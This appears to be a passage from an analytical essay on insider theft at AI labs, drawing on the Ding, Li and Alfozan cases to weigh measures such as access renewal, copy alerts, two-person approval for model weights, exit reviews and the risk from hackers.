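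The March 2024 indictment alleged that Ding avoided detection by pasting text into a notes application, saving it as PDF files and uploading those, and that a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building while Ding was in China. When Google noticed some further uploads in December 2023 and questioned him, he signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Google searched his earlier activity and found the rest only after learning that he had presented himself in Beijing as the head of another company. If this account is correct, Google had records of the earliest uploads for about 19 months before anyone checked them.

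A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended to benefit China's government or knew that his conduct would (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Prosecutors had pointed to Ding's application to a Shanghai government talent program, but he applied in late 2023, months after the main uploads.

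On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) also reports a $25,000 fine, but Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) gives the amount as $2,500. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

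Xuechen Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers and helped train its Grok models. In a complaint that appears in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), xAI alleges that on July 25, 2025, he completed the sale of about $7 million in company shares and copied trade secrets to his own devices. He resigned three days later, after accepting a job at OpenAI. xAI found the copying on August 11 in a routine review of security logs. The company says Li admitted the theft in meetings and in a handwritten note, with his lawyer present.

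These are xAI's allegations in a civil suit, although a signed admission would be strong evidence. The FBI also opened a criminal investigation, according to Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit*. The alleged recipient was an American competitor, so the case is evidence about how files leave a lab, not about foreign spying.

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, joined OpenAI in July 2025. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room around September 28, 2026. Staff found it two days later, plugged into a USB port and wrapped in toilet paper. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), security footage showed him near the room, which he was not authorized to use, about six times that month. OpenAI then installed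 a camera, which recorded him checking behind the television.

The complaint also cites chatbot prompts about building a "continuous audio recorder" and encrypting its memory card, from an account linked to Alfozan's wife (Kanchwala, 2026, *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*). OpenAI said it had no sign that he had taken weights, source code or customer data.

It is unclear whom the recordings were for. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that prosecutors cited Alfozan's frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, but they did so to argue that he might flee. They also said that the Saudi government first paid for one-way tickets home for his wife and newborn son, and that a member of the Saudi military later booked them another flight. His lawyer replied that the member of the military was a relative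 by marriage and that the wife had left because of a visa problem, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026).

Alfozan pleaded not guilty in November to one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Combs (2026) reports in *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* that he was out on bond by late that month. Prosecutors have not charged him with acting for a foreign government.

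| | Service before the first known or alleged act | Time until the company found it | How the company found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google | 3 years | About 19 months | Search of old records after it learned of his outside company |
| Xuechen Li, xAI (alleged) | 17 months | 17 days | Routine review of logs |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI (alleged) | About 15 months | About 2 days | Staff found the device |

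All three had served for much less time than Chung or Noshir Gowadia when they first spied. This does not show that newcomers are more dangerous, because at companies where most people are new, most offenders will be new even if length of service makes no difference. Li, at 17 months, was one of the longer-serving engineers at his company, which was founded in 2023.

### Documents and code

An AI engineer who copies files in bulk is doing much what Chung did with paper. But the employer has a better chance of noticing, because a lab's computers can log each copy, its size and its destination.

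Ding's case shows how a patient employee can still escape notice. If he had spread 2,000 pages evenly over a year, he would have taken about eight per working day. A daily limit on copying high enough for engineers to do their jobs would not have stopped him. The destination was more suspicious than the amount, because an engineer seldom needs to put confidential chip designs in a personal cloud account.

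Long service helps this kind of thief mainly by giving them access to more files. It may also help them learn what the company monitors, though neither advantage takes decades to acquire.

### Ideas carried in the head

Gowadia could calculate the B-2's lock-on ranges from memory long after he left Northrop. A researcher who leaves an AI lab also remembers which training methods worked and which expensive experiments failed. Knowing about the failures is often just as useful, and remembering any of this leaves no trace in the lab's logs.

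Much of this knowledge already moves between companies legally. Zeki found that 25 percent of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. California does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's separate suit against OpenAI, ruling that asking a new employee about past work is not the same as encouraging theft (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026)). She warned that a different rule could make employers liable whenever they asked about a candidate's past work.

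An employee can still break the law by disclosing a trade secret from memory, but the former employer has to show what the secret was and that someone used it. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* explains that this is hard in AI because outsiders may be unable to tell whether a stolen method contributed to a finished model without access to the other company's systems, data and development history. Investigators could compare Gowadia's nozzle file with what he had learned at Northrop, but they could not tell from a model's answers who suggested its training method.

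Long service matters most for knowledge of ideas, such as why a lab abandoned an approach and how its separate projects fit together. This knowledge may be easier to transfer than aerospace knowledge. Building a jet engine takes thousands of specialists, while Nolan writes that a relatively small group of people have the experience to train and improve the most advanced models. Thirteen of the 29 people who wrote DeepMind's paper on AlphaFold2, its protein-structure system, have left.

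An AI training method may be out of date within a year or two, while information about the B-2's infrared signature can remain useful to an enemy for as long as the aircraft flies. A former lab employee whose knowledge is a decade old, as Gowadia's was, would probably have much less to sell. Ideas also spread between labs as people change jobs, so a foreign state may be able to learn many of them by hiring someone openly.

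### Model weights

The aerospace comparison is weakest for model weights, because a single theft can deliver a finished product. This happened with the hacking tools that Peter Williams stole.

A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Copying it over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about four and a half hours. If a lab limited outgoing traffic to ten megabits per second, copying it would take more than 18 days, and security staff would have time to notice. The same limit would hardly have slowed Ding, because two thousand pages of plain text are about six megabytes and would take five seconds to send.

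Model weights are so large that labs can make them harder to steal by limiting how much data leaves the network, which does not work for documents. An insider could try to get around the limit by compressing the weights or by attaching a drive inside the data center. Keeping the weights on a few monitored systems, as RAND recommends, protects against this better than a network limit alone.

Stealing a model's weights requires only access at the right time, so a new employee with the right permissions is as dangerous as a veteran. But a foreign state might still value a long-serving source, because each set of weights becomes less useful when the lab produces a better model, and a source who stayed could supply that one too.

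Someone who receives stolen weights still needs suitable chips to run a large model and does not learn from the weights alone how the lab trained it. A country that wanted to train the next model itself would also want the lab's documents and staff.

### Renewing access and removing old permissions

Under scheduled renewal, an employee's access to a system expires after, say, six months unless a manager confirms that the job still requires it. This addresses how Chung accumulated papers from one program after another and regained access to the shuttle database in 2003.

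Managers may approve every renewal without thinking. If a lab gave each of its 3,000 technical employees 50 permissions and renewed them twice a year, managers would make 300,000 decisions a year, which would take 5,000 hours at one minute each. A lab could require managers to approve renewals only for access to weights, unreleased research and administrator accounts, where mistakes matter most.

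Removing old permissions is easier because most of the process can be automated. If an employee hasn't used a permission for 90 days, the system can cancel it and let them ask for it back. Researchers would lose little beyond occasional delays when they returned to an old project. Closing each project to everyone outside it would hinder research, because researchers often get ideas from other teams' results. The evidence from Chung's case supports removing access that people no longer need, but not sealing off every team.

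The law leaves employers largely free to limit access to their own systems if they treat people equally. A lab that applied stricter rules only to its longest-serving staff might face complaints of age discrimination. The US Supreme Court held in *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993) that years of service and age are distinct, but a rule can still be risky if an employer uses service as a stand-in for age. Applying the rule to everyone with the same access avoids this problem and also covers newer staff.

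Some labs might also repeat background checks on long-serving staff, as the government did with clearance holders. These checks would probably add little. The government's checks did not expose Chung, and a lab would have fewer records to search. Federal law also requires an employer to get an employee's written permission before buying a background report from an outside company.

### Alerts on copying

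An alert on unusual volume might have flagged Chung's downloads in 2002. Li's copying was discovered in logs within 17 days, but by then he had resigned. To keep files from leaving, a lab would have to block suspicious transfers or review them the same day.

AI researchers move huge amounts of data as part of their normal work, so an alert based on volume alone would fire constantly, nearly always over innocent people. A lab can reduce false alarms by looking for combinations of signs, such as confidential files going to a personal account shortly before someone resigns. It should also add up small transfers over many months, since Ding uploaded files over about a year.

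Researchers may stop exploring unfamiliar parts of the code if they expect to be questioned, even briefly, about each transfer.

US employers can generally monitor their own systems, although California's privacy law gives employees rights to know what information a large company collects. Whistleblowing is harder to handle because an employee who copies internal safety reports to show a regulator can look like a thief. Federal trade secret law protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law, but it does not give them unlimited permission to take material. SB 53 separately protects certain employees who report serious safety risks at large AI developers.

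In June 2026 a former xAI engineer sued the company, claiming it had fired him for raising concerns about Grok's safety and bias, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. He has yet to prove the claim, but employees who read about it may reasonably wonder who will see the alerts about them. A lab could have lawyers outside the employee's chain of command review any alert that involves safety documents.

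### Two-person approval for weights

Two-person approval prevents any employee from copying model weights out of protected storage alone. One person requests the copy, and another checks the reason before the system allows it. The US National Security Agency adopted a similar rule for its system administrators after Edward Snowden, a contractor, took a large collection of its files in 2013.

None of the aerospace engineers stole anything like model weights, but several had unsupervised access to the material they took. A lab could require approval before anyone copies weights out. This rule suits weights because people rarely need to copy them out, and researchers could still run models without approval. It would be far too slow for ordinary documents and would not protect ideas.

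The main weakness of requiring a colleague's approval is that colleagues trust each other. If one employee in 1,000 were willing to help a thief, a randomly chosen approver would almost always be honest. But an insider who can choose the approver can go to a friend, and someone who has been at the lab for years has more friends to ask. An honest colleague may also approve a respected veteran's request without reading it. Choosing the approver at random from outside the team would reduce both risks.

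The lab also has to stop administrators from disabling or bypassing the approval system. Legally, the approval system is the simplest of the measures because it treats everyone alike and does not require the lab to collect information about employees' private lives. It also implies less distrust of any one person, so staff may accept it more readily.

### Outside work and travel

While employed by Google, Ding negotiated with one Chinese company and then ran another. A rule requiring staff to report outside jobs would not have stopped him from hiding this work, but it would have given Google a clear reason to act as soon as it learned of either company. He was seeking investors, so someone could have found his new company through an ordinary search of public information.

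Travel reports are less useful. Researchers often travel abroad, and many have family overseas. Chung's contacts suggested innocent explanations for his travel, and Ding allegedly had a colleague scan his badge so that he would appear to be at work. It is more useful for a lab to ask which devices people take with them. It could give travelers a laptop with no confidential files, which would prevent a repeat of Wei Sun's trip to China with missile data on his Raytheon computer, whatever the traveler intended.

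Federal law bars employers from treating workers differently because of their national origin. It has an exception for jobs the government has placed under a national security program, but most jobs at AI labs do not seem to qualify. A lab can require everyone with access to model weights to report paid work for a foreign company, but it would run a serious legal risk if it asked only employees born in China. California also restricts employers from controlling their workers' political activities, so a rule on outside work should cover conflicts of interest but not political activity.

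The rule should be narrow for practical reasons too. If researchers have to report every conference dinner, the important reports will be hard to find, and people may come to fear that the form is meant to catch them out.

### Leaving the lab and afterward

Reviewing what each departing employee copied in their last month would have caught Chung's last-minute downloads and the copying that xAI alleges Li did, but it would have missed Ding's main uploads, which ended about eight months before he resigned. For people with access to the most sensitive files, the review should go back at least two years, if the lab keeps records that long.

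The review should happen before an employee's last day, while they still have company devices and a reason to cooperate. It should also be routine, so that an interview is not an accusation. Li gave xAI permission to search his accounts, but the company alleges that he had already changed the password to an important account.

A lab has little power over former staff. The sales proved against Gowadia began 16 years after he left Northrop, and no exit interview could have prevented them. But a lab can still remind former staff what they must keep secret and give them someone to call if a supposed recruiter asks odd questions. Fake consulting companies approach people who have left their jobs, and an honest former employee may be glad of advice.

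Whether labs can impose longer restrictions depends on where their staff work. Business Insider reported in 2025 that DeepMind had paid some staff in Britain to stay out of the industry for up to a year. California's ban on such agreements rules this out for most American lab employees. A year's delay would protect recent research better than it would prevent espionage, because a ban on taking a job would not deter a spy.

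Exit agreements can also silence people who have done nothing wrong. In 2024, OpenAI dropped terms under which departing employees could lose vested shares unless they promised not to criticize the company. A confidentiality agreement that clearly allows reports to regulators is easier to defend, and former employees are more likely to take it seriously.

### The case for worrying more about newcomers and hackers

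A lab could reasonably spend most of its security budget on risks other than long-serving staff. Long-serving employees are a small minority at the fastest-growing labs, and recent hires have had less time to earn trust. RAND's list includes the risk of a state placing its own candidate in a job. The defense cases offer only limited reassurance about this risk. Very few known American spies took a job in order to spy, but the government had vetted most of these spies before they started work.

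Most of the methods on RAND's list do not require a disloyal employee. A hacker can exploit a software flaw, steal a password or attack a supplier. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system the year before and taken details from employees' discussions, though not from the systems that held its models. A foreign service may prefer hacking to recruiting an engineer, since its officers can work from their own country and do not risk arrest.

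Three insider cases are too few to show whether insiders or hackers are the greater danger, and successful thieves of either kind may remain undiscovered. The argument for focusing on newcomers and hackers is strong for model weights, which someone can take in a day, but weaker for research knowledge. Veterans have deeper knowledge, and hackers can steal only the parts that people have written down.

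Removing permissions that engineers no longer use also limits what hackers can take, because hackers often work through employees' accounts. Someone who steals the password of an engineer with six years of accumulated permissions can reach everything that engineer can, even if the engineer is completely loyal.
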